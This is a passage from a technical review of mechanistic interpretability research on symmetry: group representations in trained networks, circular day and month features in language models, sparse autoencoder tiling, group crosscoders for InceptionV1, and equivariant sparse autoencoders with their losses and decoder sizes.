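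This also explains why networks learn some irreducible representations more often than others. A full circuit for the standard representation of S5 needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. S5 has another four-dimensional representation, which networks learn less often. Its smallest set of permuted vectors has ten members, so its circuit needs 10 × 10 = 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a high bound in less time than trying every input. For 45 of 100 networks trained on S5, their own explanation gave a bound of at least 95%, and on average it took about a third as long as trying every input. The coset explanation never gave a bound above 0%. A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because one loose estimate can ruin the bound, and their own explanation also failed for about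 half the networks. However, they also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset method and got broadly similar results, so those interventions are only weak evidence for the coset explanation.

Later theory supports the link between neurons and irreducible representations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that an idealised form of training almost surely drives each neuron of a two-layer network towards a single irreducible representation. For modular addition, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequency to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start. The number of frequencies varies with the architecture. *Uncovering a Universal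 Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found about n/2 frequencies in simple one-layer networks trained on addition modulo n, and far fewer in one-layer transformers.

### Days and months in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles in language models trained on ordinary text. They clustered similar dictionary directions in SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. Three of the 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

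Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions about months and 29 of 49 about days. Mistral 7B correctly answered 125 about months and 31 about days. GPT-2 did very badly on both, although it also has the circles.

To change the day inside the model, they then found a plane in which the activations for the days lay near a circle, moved the current day's point to another day's position, and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the other day almost as strongly as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt about that day. The circle therefore contains nearly all the information about the day that the model uses in this task.

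The plane found with the SAE also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where the researchers fitted both planes, it was slightly less effective than the plane fitted directly to the activations. When they reused both planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still worked, but the directly fitted plane had no effect.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle, but it finds the answer by adding six to eight, August's number, and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating August six steps around the circle. The addition uses periodic features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. A matrix that maps each month's activation to the next month's can therefore describe the activations well even if the model never applies that matrix.

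It is also unclear whether positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moves Monday's point towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous circle of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

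Gupta and colleagues also moved a day's point halfway towards the next day, which changed the model's prediction of an event's hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved points inwards along the line from one day to the centre, and didn't fill the gaps between days. These results suggest seven separate states, which form an orbit of the seven-member group of day shifts rather than of continuous rotation. Days are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

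### Why word statistics produce circles

Language models represent the months on a circle without being trained to do so. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle to how often words appear near each other. They find that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Their proofs concern simple word embedding models, which assign each word a vector so that the dot products between vectors approximately match these relative frequencies.

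For example, suppose the four seasons have co-occurrence scores of 1.5 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and −0.5 for opposite ones. Subtracting the average, 0.5, leaves 1, 0 and −1. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these dot products, so the seasons lie evenly spaced on a circle. In general, a table of scores that depends only on distance commutes with the shift from each word to the next. By Schur's lemma, it does not mix different irreducible parts, so the embeddings consist of sines and cosines.

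Karkada and colleagues deleted all the data on months occurring with other months. In the remaining statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". The theory doesn't cover how large language models use context, but the shapes it predicts match their activations well.

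In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to any finite group and some continuous ones. They tested it on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetry group contains transpositions, which move every note by the same interval, and inversions, which exchange major and minor chords. Exact symmetry under this group accounted for 82% of the variation in how often chords occur together, and the predicted chord vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones.

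For stars and other objects in the sky, the group is the rotations of a sphere. In five of the seven language models that Storan and colleagues examined, the activations followed spherical harmonics, the spherical equivalent of sines and cosines on a circle. Word embeddings from four astronomy books matched less closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55.

Networks don't always arrange features in a circle when the features' correlations are cyclic. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress 12 features whose correlations followed a cycle. Linear autoencoders always reproduced the circular structure in the data. ReLU autoencoders did the same when the code was very narrow, but with 6 to 10 dimensions they arranged the features in opposite pairs.

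### How SAEs cover a curve

A finite group gives each feature a finite number of versions, but under a continuous group the orbit of a feature direction is usually a curve, which a standard SAE has to cover with separate directions. If the curve is a circle and only one latent may fire at a time, four evenly spaced latents miss 18% of the squared length on average, eight miss 5%, and 24 miss 0.6%. The error never reaches zero, so a larger dictionary can always use more latents on the same circle.

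If two latents can fire together, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild every point exactly. But midway between two of the directions, both latents must equal 1 to rebuild a vector of length 1, so the L1 penalty is twice as large as it would be with a single latent aligned with that vector. With eight evenly spaced directions, the two latents at a midpoint add up to only 1.08. Both TopK and the L1 penalty therefore favour covering the circle with many neighbouring latents, or *tiling* it. Engels and colleagues relied on this when they searched for clusters of similar directions.

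*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates tiling with SAEs of 4, 8 and 24 latents trained on a circle, which is a simple *feature manifold* (a curve or surface of activations along which a property varies). The extra latents reduced the loss only slightly. In a large SAE, though, even a slight improvement on a common feature could reduce the loss more than learning a rare one, which would leave the rare feature out of the dictionary.

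SAEs trained on real models also tile. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs preserve the shape of such manifolds but spread it over many latents. On the curve for years, for example, each latent responded to a limited stretch, much as each curve detector in InceptionV1 responds to a limited range of angles. TopK SAEs tended to separate points by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty tended to separate them by straight boundaries. The number of latents on a curve and the borders between them therefore depend partly on the SAE, and a researcher who reads each latent as a separate concept would count too many concepts.

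A single block of two coordinates, gated by its length, can represent a whole circle because it stores position as an angle. This works for a flat circle, but many curves bend through more than two dimensions. The months in Storan and colleagues' word embeddings occupy two planes. The median step from one month to the next is 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 in the second, close to the 30 and 60 expected under exact symmetry. Two blocks can describe this curve, but an SAE that represents them as unrelated features would not capture that both encode the time of year.

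Blocks are also a poor fit for features with a few separate states. If Gupta and colleagues are right about weekdays, seven latents describe the days better than a continuous angle, since most angles correspond to no day. The same applies to quarter turns of an image, which need only a few permuted copies of each latent.

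## Dictionaries trained on rotated images, 2024 to 2025

An ordinary SAE's dictionary does not record that one curve is a rotated version of another. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, a 2024 workshop paper, the interpretability researcher Liv Gorton examined what such SAEs learn about curves. Later that year she trained a dictionary on rotated and flipped copies of each image, which makes the relation between the copies visible.

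### Curve features without a neuron

Gorton trained SAEs on the activations that ImageNet photographs produced in the first five layers of InceptionV1. The fifth layer, mixed3b, contains the ten well-known curve neurons. She sampled ten positions from each photograph, favouring those with large activations because most positions show background and produce small activations. The SAEs processed five billion activation vectors during training.

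To save computation, the SAE for mixed3b covered only the branch of the layer with 5 by 5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve neurons. Gorton later trained an SAE on the whole layer and found that many features are spread over several branches, so an SAE limited to one branch misses parts of them. Curve features were among the least affected, as they were disproportionately common among the features concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight in that branch.

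She tested the latents with artificial curves drawn at many angles and sizes, a method that Cammarata, Goh and colleagues developed in *Curve Detectors* (2020) to study the curve neurons. Some latents responded almost exactly like the known neurons. Others responded most strongly to curves at angles in the gaps between those neurons' peak responses.

Gorton also examined one of the neurons that respond to curves at two angles, and found that it contributes mainly to three latents. Two of these respond to one curve each, and the third responds to both. She suspected that the third was a flaw in the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. In these, the double-curve latent's maximum response was lower and the single-curve latents' maximum responses were higher.

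The L1 penalty should have this effect because when a curve activates both its own latent and a shared one, their combined strength is greater than a single latent would need if it pointed straight at the curve's activations. But this makes the prominence of the double-curve latent depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

The penalty could also produce some of the new curve detectors. It favours covering a range of angles with many neighbouring latents, so an SAE with spare latents can reduce its loss by adding curve detectors at intermediate angles, even if the network represents angle as a continuous quantity. The new latents are good evidence that the activations distinguish these angles, but not that the network has a particular number of curve features. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives example results without counting the new detectors.

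### Near-duplicate latents

A larger SAE on the same layer shows signs of tiling. For *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Gorton and colleagues trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on the 480 channels of mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of the latents had a neighbour that pointed in almost the same direction. However, some of these may just be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent. SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 had far fewer near-duplicates, and in the one the team checked, each near-duplicate's neighbour was dead.

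The team also simulated how many latents tiling could waste. If adding latents to a single common feature keeps slowly reducing the loss, an SAE with 100 million latents may learn only 3 million features. But tiling largely stopped in their experiments when the feature's strength varied as well as its angle. The SAEs then used only about two latents per dimension, or four for a flat circle. Strength probably varies in InceptionV1 too, since a faint curve should produce a weaker response than a sharp one. The flat circle is a poor model of the curve neurons, though, because they fire one after another as a curve turns, so their activations trace a loop through many more than two dimensions.

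Training an ordinary SAE on rotated images doesn't change how it treats orientation. Mohan and colleagues trained SAEs for vision transformers on 256 photographs, each turned by a random angle so that no orientation was more common than the others. The latents that responded selectively to the angle of stripes typically fell to half their peak response when the stripes turned by 15 to 40 degrees. According to the fitted curve, a latent that falls to half its peak at 40 degrees keeps about 19% of its peak response after a quarter turn, and one that falls to half at 15 degrees keeps practically none, so different latents represent the stripes before and after the turn.

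### Blood cells and microscope images

Orientation usually carries no meaning in images of cells, since blood cells, for example, have no natural upright position. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on the activations of DinoBloom, a vision transformer for blood cells, using 41,906 images of single cells. For each patient, they counted how many patches of the patient's cell images activated each latent. A simple classifier used these counts to distinguish between four subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia and healthy donors, with an F1 score of 0.83, similar to that of an existing deep learning method. Experts judged 32 of the 50 latents most typical of one subtype to be specific to it, but only 10 of 50 for another subtype.

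This SAE's loss contains only the reconstruction error and an L1 penalty. If four latents represent the same pattern at four angles, the pattern's count is split among them, and the classifier has to learn to add the four counts. Dasdelen and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024), in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, studied networks trained on microscope images of cells, many with altered genes. They replaced the SAE's encoder with a search that picks the five dictionary directions closest to the activations, subtracts their contribution and repeats this 20 times. Only 341 of the 8,192 directions were almost unused, compared with 8,026 in a TopK SAE. They also rescaled the activations so that variation common among untreated cells counted for less. The resulting features were almost as selective for particular genetic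 changes as 964 measurements that experts designed by hand.

Erdogan and Lucic cite both projects as examples of SAE research that overlooks symmetry. The omission may matter less for the microscope images, which usually show several cells lying at different angles. Donhauser and colleagues averaged the activations over all patches of each image before training the dictionary, which may have cancelled out some of the information about orientation.

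### Group crosscoders

A *crosscoder* is an SAE that reads and reconstructs several sets of activations at once, usually from several layers of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives its encoder as

z = ReLU(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + W_Lh_L + b)

where h₁ to h_L are the activations of L layers. A separate decoder for each layer then reconstructs that layer from the shared code z. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, replaced the layers with transformed versions of the same image, all taken from mixed3b.

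Her group has 32 members, made up of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and the same rotations combined with a flip. She calls it D32 after its total number of members. D4, which has eight members, is named after its four rotations, and under that convention her group would be D16.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose ten positions in the layer's grid for each ImageNet photograph, favouring large activations. The positions must lie inside a circle, so that rotation doesn't bring in effects from the edge of the image.
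2. Run all 32 versions of the photograph through InceptionV1. Undo each transformation on the grid of activations, so that a position refers to the same point of the photograph in every version.
3. Encode only the 480 activations from the original photograph, x₀, as z = ReLU(Ux₀ + b).
4. Decode z into predictions for all 32 versions, x̂ = Dz + c. This gives 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers.

Training minimises the average over all examples of

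‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖Dᵢ‖

where x contains the actual activations for all 32 versions and Dᵢ is the dictionary vector of latent i. The penalty multiplies each latent by the length of its dictionary vector. Without this factor, the crosscoder could avoid the penalty by making the latents smaller and the dictionary vectors longer.

Each dictionary vector consists of 32 *blocks* of 480 numbers. Each block gives the direction that represents the feature after one of the transformations. If a matrix M described a transformation exactly, the block for that transformation could be M times the block for the original image. The group crosscoder learns every block separately, so it can be used even if no such matrix exists, but the blocks aren't guaranteed to be consistent with one another.

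Researchers often interpret a latent by generating an image that activates it strongly. Because this method reads only the original photograph, they can do this as they would for an ordinary SAE, without computing 32 versions of the image at every step. Gorton had previously tried recording how each latent in an existing SAE responded to every version of every image, but the resulting lists were so long that they were hard to compare.

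### Shifting and reversing the blocks

The blocks make it possible to recognise two latents as rotated versions of each other. Take a layer with only the four edge detectors (up, right, down, left), and let the group be C4 with clockwise turns. For a single edge, each block has a 1 for one detector and a 0 for the other three, so the table gives only the name of the detector with the 1. The dictionary vectors for two of the edges would be:

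| Latent | Original | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge facing up | up | right | down | left |
| Edge facing right | right | down | left | up |

An ordinary SAE learns only the first column. The two directions there have a cosine similarity of 0, just like those of two unrelated features. The full vectors also have a similarity of 0, but if we shift the blocks in the first row one place to the left, the rows become identical and the similarity is 1. Gorton therefore scores two latents by their best match over the whole group:

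similarity(i, j) = maximum over g of cos(Dᵢ, gDⱼ)

Here g rearranges the blocks of Dⱼ and leaves the order of the numbers inside each block unchanged. With flips included, the first half of the blocks belongs to the rotations and the second half to the rotations followed by a flip. For the eight members of D4, with r for a quarter turn and sr for a quarter turn followed by a flip, the rearrangements are

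```
original    e    r    r²   r³   |   s    sr   sr²  sr³
rotation    r    r²   r³   e    |   sr   sr²  sr³  s
flip        s    sr³  sr²  sr   |   e    r³   r²   r
```

A rotation shifts the blocks by one place within each half. A flip swaps the halves and, within each half, reverses the order of all the blocks except the first. The order reverses because flipping an image and then turning it clockwise gives the same picture as turning it anticlockwise and then flipping it.

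The rule printed in Gorton's paper reverses only the second half. That can't be right, because flipping an image twice restores it, but applying this rule twice doesn't restore the original order. If her code follows the printed rule, the score is too low for some pairs of mirror-image features, such as left-handed and right-handed spirals. Symmetrical curves and lines are unaffected, because rotation alone can match them to their mirror images.

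### Feature families and angles of repetition

Gorton used the similarity scores to map the latents with UMAP, which places similar items close together in two dimensions. The latents formed distinct clusters that largely matched the feature families researchers had previously described in this layer. Some clusters were also ordered internally, such as one for divots and corners in which the shapes ranged from angular to curved. A map of an ordinary SAE's latents showed some structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

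This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the new dictionary. For the ordinary SAE, Gorton used plain cosine similarity, which can't identify rotated copies, so the clearer clusters may come largely from maximising the score over the group. She judged the clusters by eye, and the families are an uncertain standard. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the neurons of this layer into families in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, but they call the families ad hoc and say that many are categories of convenience.

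The blocks also show the symmetry of a single feature. Gorton calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of blocks within a dictionary vector. If a feature is invariant to a transformation, blocks that differ by that transformation should be nearly the same. She shows results for three latents, ranging from a detector for strong curves to one for straight lines. The blocks of the curve detectors match again only after 360 degrees, while those of the line detector also match after 180. This is a small success for the method, because the crosscoder was trained without information about which features are unchanged by a half turn.

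The evidence comes from one layer of one network, an image classifier from 2014. Gorton reports no reconstruction error, so it is unclear how well the latents predict the activations of the rotated images. Interpolation may also have affected the blocks, because only eight of the 32 transformations map a square grid exactly onto itself. The others require interpolating both the image and the grid of activations.

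Another drawback, which Erdogan and Lucic point out, is that the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of transformations. Much of this growth is repetition. Photographs contain curves at many angles, so the crosscoder still needs a separate latent for each angle, and only the similarity score connects these latents afterwards. A symmetrical curve has 16 versions under D32, because one flip leaves it unchanged. If the crosscoder learned a latent for each version, their dictionary vectors would contain 16 × 32 = 512 blocks but only 16 different directions.

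If the activations transform linearly, two matrices, one for the smallest rotation and one for the flip, are enough to generate all the other blocks from the first. Each matrix is 480 by 480, so together they have 460,800 entries, about as many as the extra blocks of 31 latents.

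## Equivariant sparse autoencoders and how they work, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, Ege Erdogan and Ana Lucic at the University of Amsterdam proposed an SAE that stores each feature once and uses a matrix to produce its rotated versions. They presented it in a workshop paper, *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, and released a revision in 2026 as *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*. The workshop paper covers 90-degree rotations of synthetic images. The revision also covers flips, as well as images of galaxies and blood cells.

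### The hypothesis under group symmetries

An ordinary SAE trained on images at all angles needs a separate latent for each orientation in which a feature can appear. Its encoder has to represent both an image's content and its rotation in a single code. Erdogan and Lucic argue that this greatly increases the number of features and makes them harder to identify.

Their alternative starts from an extension of the linear representation hypothesis. For every transformation g there is a matrix ρ(g) such that

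ψ(gx) = ρ(g)ψ(x) = z₁(x)ρ(g)D₁ + z₂(x)ρ(g)D₂ + … + z_C(x)ρ(g)D_C

Transforming the input leaves the sparse coefficients z unchanged and moves every feature direction D by the same matrix.

The second equals sign needs no new assumption, because a matrix applied to a sum acts on each term. The hypothesis therefore combines the claim that activations are sparse sums of directions with the claim that each transformation has one matrix that predicts its effect. These claims are hard to satisfy together when features outnumber dimensions, because where the matrix sends m independent directions already determines it, and it must also map every other feature correctly.

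The coefficients stay the same only relative to the moved directions. A sideways picture is also an input, so under the original hypothesis it has coefficients along the unmoved directions too. If these matched the upright picture's coefficients, the two activation vectors would be equal and the layer would be invariant. To describe all versions of a picture with one set of coefficients, we have to choose one version as the reference, called the *canonical input*.

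### An invariant SAE and two matrices

The SAE takes the activations of any version of a picture and reconstructs those of the canonical version, so its latents should be the same for the whole orbit. A matrix M then maps the reconstruction to the orientation of the input picture. In contrast, Gorton's group crosscoder takes the activations of one version and predicts those of all versions.

For rotations by 90 degrees, M represents one quarter turn, and Mᵖ represents p of them. For D4 a second matrix R represents the flip. If x is the canonical input, g the quarter turn and h the flip, the full prediction is

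ψ(gᵖhᑫx) ≈ MᵖRᑫ SAE(ψ(gᵖhᑫx))

where SAE(·) means encoding and then decoding. The same scheme works for any group whose members all have the form gᵖhᑫ, which includes the cyclic groups and the dihedral groups (rotations with flips). Groups with more generators need more matrices.

The four edge detectors, which measure edges facing up, right, down and left, illustrate the whole process. Suppose a horizon produces one edge facing up, with direction (1, 0, 0, 0), and a thin vertical pole produces one edge facing right and one facing left, with direction (0, 1, 0, 1). A picture with a horizon of strength 3 and a pole of strength 2 has activations (3, 2, 0, 2). For a clockwise quarter turn, M is again the cyclic shift by one place.

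| Clockwise turn | Activations | Latents (horizon, pole) | SAE output | Output times Mᵖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (3, 2, 0, 2) | 3, 2 | (3, 2, 0, 2) | (3, 2, 0, 2) |
| 90° | (2, 3, 2, 0) | 3, 2 | (3, 2, 0, 2) | (2, 3, 2, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 2, 3, 2) | 3, 2 | (3, 2, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 3, 2) |
| 270° | (2, 0, 2, 3) | 3, 2 | (3, 2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 2, 3) |

An ordinary SAE would use six latents for these pictures, while the invariant SAE needs two. The ordinary SAE would use four for the horizon but only two for the pole, because the pole looks the same after a half turn.

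We can apply M to the dictionary instead of the output. M moves the horizon's direction to (0, 1, 0, 0) and the pole's to (1, 0, 1, 0), and 3 times the first plus 2 times the second is (2, 3, 2, 0), as in the table. The pole's direction returns to where it started after two steps, and the horizon's after four. Erdogan and Lucic suggest comparing the columns of D with those of MᵖD to see which features are invariant and which are equivariant, similar to how Gorton compared the blocks of her dictionary vectors.

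In a real network neither part is exact. If x̂ is the SAE's output, the total error splits into two terms:

ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖx̂ = [ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)] + Mᵖ[ψ(x) − x̂]

The first bracket is the error of M. The second is the SAE's error after M is applied to it, which may stretch it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a matrix A transforms the activations, applying A to the dictionary and adjusting the encoder to match gives exactly the same latents. But the squared error stays the same for every possible error only if A preserves lengths. The cyclic shift preserves lengths, but a learned M may not. If M doubles lengths along some direction, the SAE's squared error along that direction quadruples.

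### Three losses

Erdogan and Lucic tried three ways of training the SAE. Writing E(·) for the latents, x for the canonical input and gx for a transformed copy, the losses are

canonical: ‖ψ(x) − SAE(ψ(gx))‖²

latent: ‖ψ(x) − SAE(ψ(x))‖² + λ‖E(ψ(x)) − E(ψ(gx))‖²

output: ‖ψ(x) − SAE(ψ(x))‖² + λ‖SAE(ψ(x)) − SAE(ψ(gx))‖²

The canonical loss trains reconstruction and invariance with a single term, and every transformed picture updates both the encoder and the dictionary. The other two losses reconstruct only canonical inputs and add a separate term for invariance. In the latent loss, this term compares codes, so transformed pictures update the encoder but never the dictionary. In the output loss, the term compares reconstructions, so transformed pictures update both the encoder and the dictionary. The weight λ is 1 in all the experiments.

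Erdogan and Lucic credit the canonical loss to Jin, Shrivastava and Fletcher (2024), who trained autoencoders to turn one image in an orbit into another in *Learning Group Actions on Latent Representations*. Those autoencoders apply the rotation to part of the code before decoding it, whereas the equivariant SAE leaves the code unchanged and applies M to the decoder's output.

All three losses push the latents towards invariance, but the canonical and output losses do so indirectly because they only compare reconstructions. An SAE can produce the same reconstruction from different codes. For example, it could use two latents with the same dictionary direction, one for the horizon in upright pictures and another for the horizon in sideways ones, which would waste a latent without raising the loss.

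The latent loss penalises such a pair. But unless the dictionary vectors have a fixed length, training can lower the invariance term by shrinking the latents and lengthening the dictionary vectors, without making the codes more alike relative to their size.

### Why the encoder has two layers

The equivariant SAE's encoder has two linear layers instead of the usual one, with a ReLU between them and TopK at the end. Erdogan and Lucic cite earlier evidence that more expressive encoders can find more interpretable features. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved that a one-layer encoder can't always recover the correct sparse code, even when the activations determine it. They also found that encoders with more layers gave more interpretable features on GPT-2's activations.

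The difficulty arises, for example, with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If at most two features are active, each activation vector has exactly one correct code. Suppose a one-layer encoder takes the activation vector v and computes the first latent as ReLU(u·v + b).

- For v = sD₁ the latent must equal s, whatever the strength s. This requires b = 0 and u·D₁ = 1.
- For v = D₁ + D₂ the latent must equal 1. This sum is −D₃, so u·D₃ = −1.
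- For v = D₁ + D₃ it must also equal 1, so u·D₂ = −1.

The three directions add up to zero, so the three products must too. But 1 − 1 − 1 is −1, so no such u exists.

Invariance is another reason to use a second layer. A nonconstant one-layer latent has the same value for all four turns of every activation vector only if its weights on the four edge detectors are equal. It then measures only the total amount of edge, which is 7 for the picture with the horizon and the pole, and not how much belongs to each.

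A two-layer encoder can separate them. Its hidden units can compute the total and the four differences ReLU(v₁ − v₃), ReLU(v₃ − v₁), ReLU(v₂ − v₄) and ReLU(v₄ − v₂). The differences add up to 3 for both (3, 2, 0, 2) and (2, 3, 2, 0), which is the strength of the horizon. Subtracting this from the total and halving the result gives 2, the strength of the pole.

The revised experiments use small hidden layers, with 64 units for artificial data and 128 for activations of real networks. For 256 activations and 2,048 latents, an encoder with 128 hidden units has 294,912 weights, compared with 524,288 for a single-layer encoder. The hidden layer makes the encoder more flexible in one way, but also restricts it because all 2,048 latents depend on the same 128 numbers.

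Erdogan and Lucic argue that such a simple encoder won't detect features that require more computation than one layer of the base model is likely to perform. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because the encoder for the horizon merges four edge detectors into one latent whether or not the network ever combines them. If later layers treat the four directions separately, "a horizon at any angle" is a better description of the pictures than of the network.

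The workshop version also compared SAEs with different encoders. The equivariant SAEs had two-layer encoders with 512 hidden units, while the ordinary SAEs had one-layer encoders, so either the symmetry or the extra layer could have caused a difference between them. In the revision, all the SAEs have the same two-layer encoder.

### Learning M and R

M and R learn from the network's activations, independently of the SAE. They minimise

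‖ψ(gᵖhᑫx) − MᵖRᑫψ(x)‖²

over the pictures x and all values of p and q. Researchers can train the matrices before, after or alongside the SAE, and on different data. For example, a general collection of images could supply M for an SAE specialised in one kind of cell, though Erdogan and Lucic used the same data for both. For a network that is equivariant by design, they can skip this step and use the known matrices.

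Both matrices start as the identity, which corresponds to invariant activations. Training moves them away from it only as far as needed to fit the data, which is how the design adapts to networks with different degrees of equivariance. The identity is also a convenient starting point because the loss contains powers of M, and powers of the identity don't grow or shrink. If M instead doubled vectors in some direction, its fourth power would multiply them by 16.

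Training the SAE doesn't require the activations to transform linearly. The encoder only has to work out the canonical activations from the transformed ones, and it can use its nonlinearity to do so. If no accurate M exists, the latents may still be nearly invariant, but the final reconstruction will be inaccurate.

M⁴ should equal the identity. The loss encourages this, since its p = 4 term compares M⁴ψ(x) with ψ(x), but the design doesn't enforce it. In the horizon example, if the data include different mixtures of horizon and pole, the cyclic shift is the only matrix that makes the loss zero. With real activations, the relation holds only approximately, and the errors matter more for larger groups because they compound. For example, if M represents a one-degree rotation and shrinks a vector by 1% at each step, the vector has less than 3% of its length left after a full turn.

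The loss does less to enforce the relation between rotations and flips. A flip reverses the direction of a turn, so RM should equal M³R, but the loss always applies R first and so never compares the two. In the example, a left-to-right flip leaves the horizon and the vertical pole unchanged, so R can remain the identity with zero loss. But flipping the picture after a quarter turn changes its activations from (2, 3, 2, 0) to (2, 0, 2, 3), whereas an identity R would leave them unchanged.

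The mistake doesn't harm reconstruction, because every element of D4 has the form gᵖhᑫ and the loss covers all eight. It would mislead someone who used R to flip an image that had already been rotated, or who treated M and R as a group representation. If the canonical activations span the whole space, an accurate R must also be correct for rotated images.

An extra penalty on M⁴ − I and RM − M³R could make these relations hold more closely. *MatrixNet* (2025) takes a similar approach in a network that learns matrices for group elements. Its architecture guarantees the general group axioms, but additional loss terms penalize violations of the relations specific to each group, so those relations hold only approximately. For C4, a designer could make M⁴ = I hold exactly by learning a change of coordinates and building M from ones, minus ones and quarter-turn blocks, but would have to choose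 how many of each to include.

### The size of the decoder

Sharing one matrix, M, among all features makes the decoder much smaller than a group crosscoder's. For a layer with 256 activations and 2,048 latents, the dictionary has 256 × 2,048 = 524,288 entries, and M adds 256 × 256 = 65,536. A group crosscoder stores 256 numbers for each pair of latent and transformation.

| Decoder | Numbers for C4 | Numbers for D4 |
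|---|---|---|
| Group crosscoder with 2,048 latents | 2,097,152 | 4,194,304 |
| Ordinary SAE with 2,048 latents for each orientation | 2,097,152 | 4,194,304 |
| Equivariant SAE with 2,048 latents, including M and R | 589,824 | 655,360 |

The difference in useful capacity can be even larger, because some of the crosscoder's 2,048 latents may be rotated copies of one another. But the equivariant SAE, unlike the crosscoder, relies on one matrix being right for all features.

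As with AlexNet, a full matrix covering every position and channel of a large convolutional layer would be impractical. For galaxies, Erdogan and Lucic treat the 256 channels at each position as a separate input, which keeps M at 256 by 256.

### The missing rotation index

The latents for the horizon and the pole are 3 and 2 at every angle, so they don't encode how far the picture is turned. The decoder outputs the canonical activations, and someone has to supply the rotation index p so that Mᵖ can transform them to the right orientation. This is easy when researchers rotate the images themselves. But a probe trained on the output of Mᵖ receives p indirectly, so its success at identifying a shape's orientation doesn't mean that the latents encode it.

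Winter and colleagues use another network to predict the group element. For a small group, it might be enough to apply every power of M to the SAE's output and keep the power that brings it closest to the actual activations. If the activations are (2, 3, 2, 0) and the SAE's output is (3, 2, 0, 2), the squared distances for p = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 0, 10 and 18, so the best match is p = 1, a quarter turn. In a nearly invariant layer, the candidates would lie close together, so small errors could change which one is closest.

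When p is known, a simpler method is to train an ordinary SAE only on canonical inputs, use M to undo the rotation of the activations, encode and decode them, and apply Mᵖ to the result. By Yao and colleagues' argument, this is equivalent to transforming the dictionary and encoder together, so an accurate M gives the same latents at every orientation without an invariance loss. The invariant encoder has the advantage of working when the rotation is unknown. The revision's five baselines don't include the simpler method, so the experiments don't isolate what the invariance training adds.

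### Angles between objects and the canonical input

The design removes only rotations of the whole picture. If a horizontal cable above the horizon replaces the vertical pole, the activations are 3(1, 0, 0, 0) + 2(1, 0, 1, 0) = (5, 0, 2, 0), because the cable has one edge facing up and one facing down. No rotation turns the picture with the pole into the picture with the cable, and an SAE has to distinguish them. The hand-made encoder gives 3 and 2 for both, so it can't. With upright horizons as the canonical inputs, the SAE needs a third latent for bars parallel to the horizon.

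Three latents are still fewer than six, but the proportional reduction shrinks as the number of independent angles grows. Suppose every picture contains ten different asymmetrical objects, each at its own angle. An ordinary SAE needs 40 latents under C4. If the canonical version of each picture has one particular object upright, the equivariant SAE needs one latent for that object and four for each of the other nine, or 37 in all.

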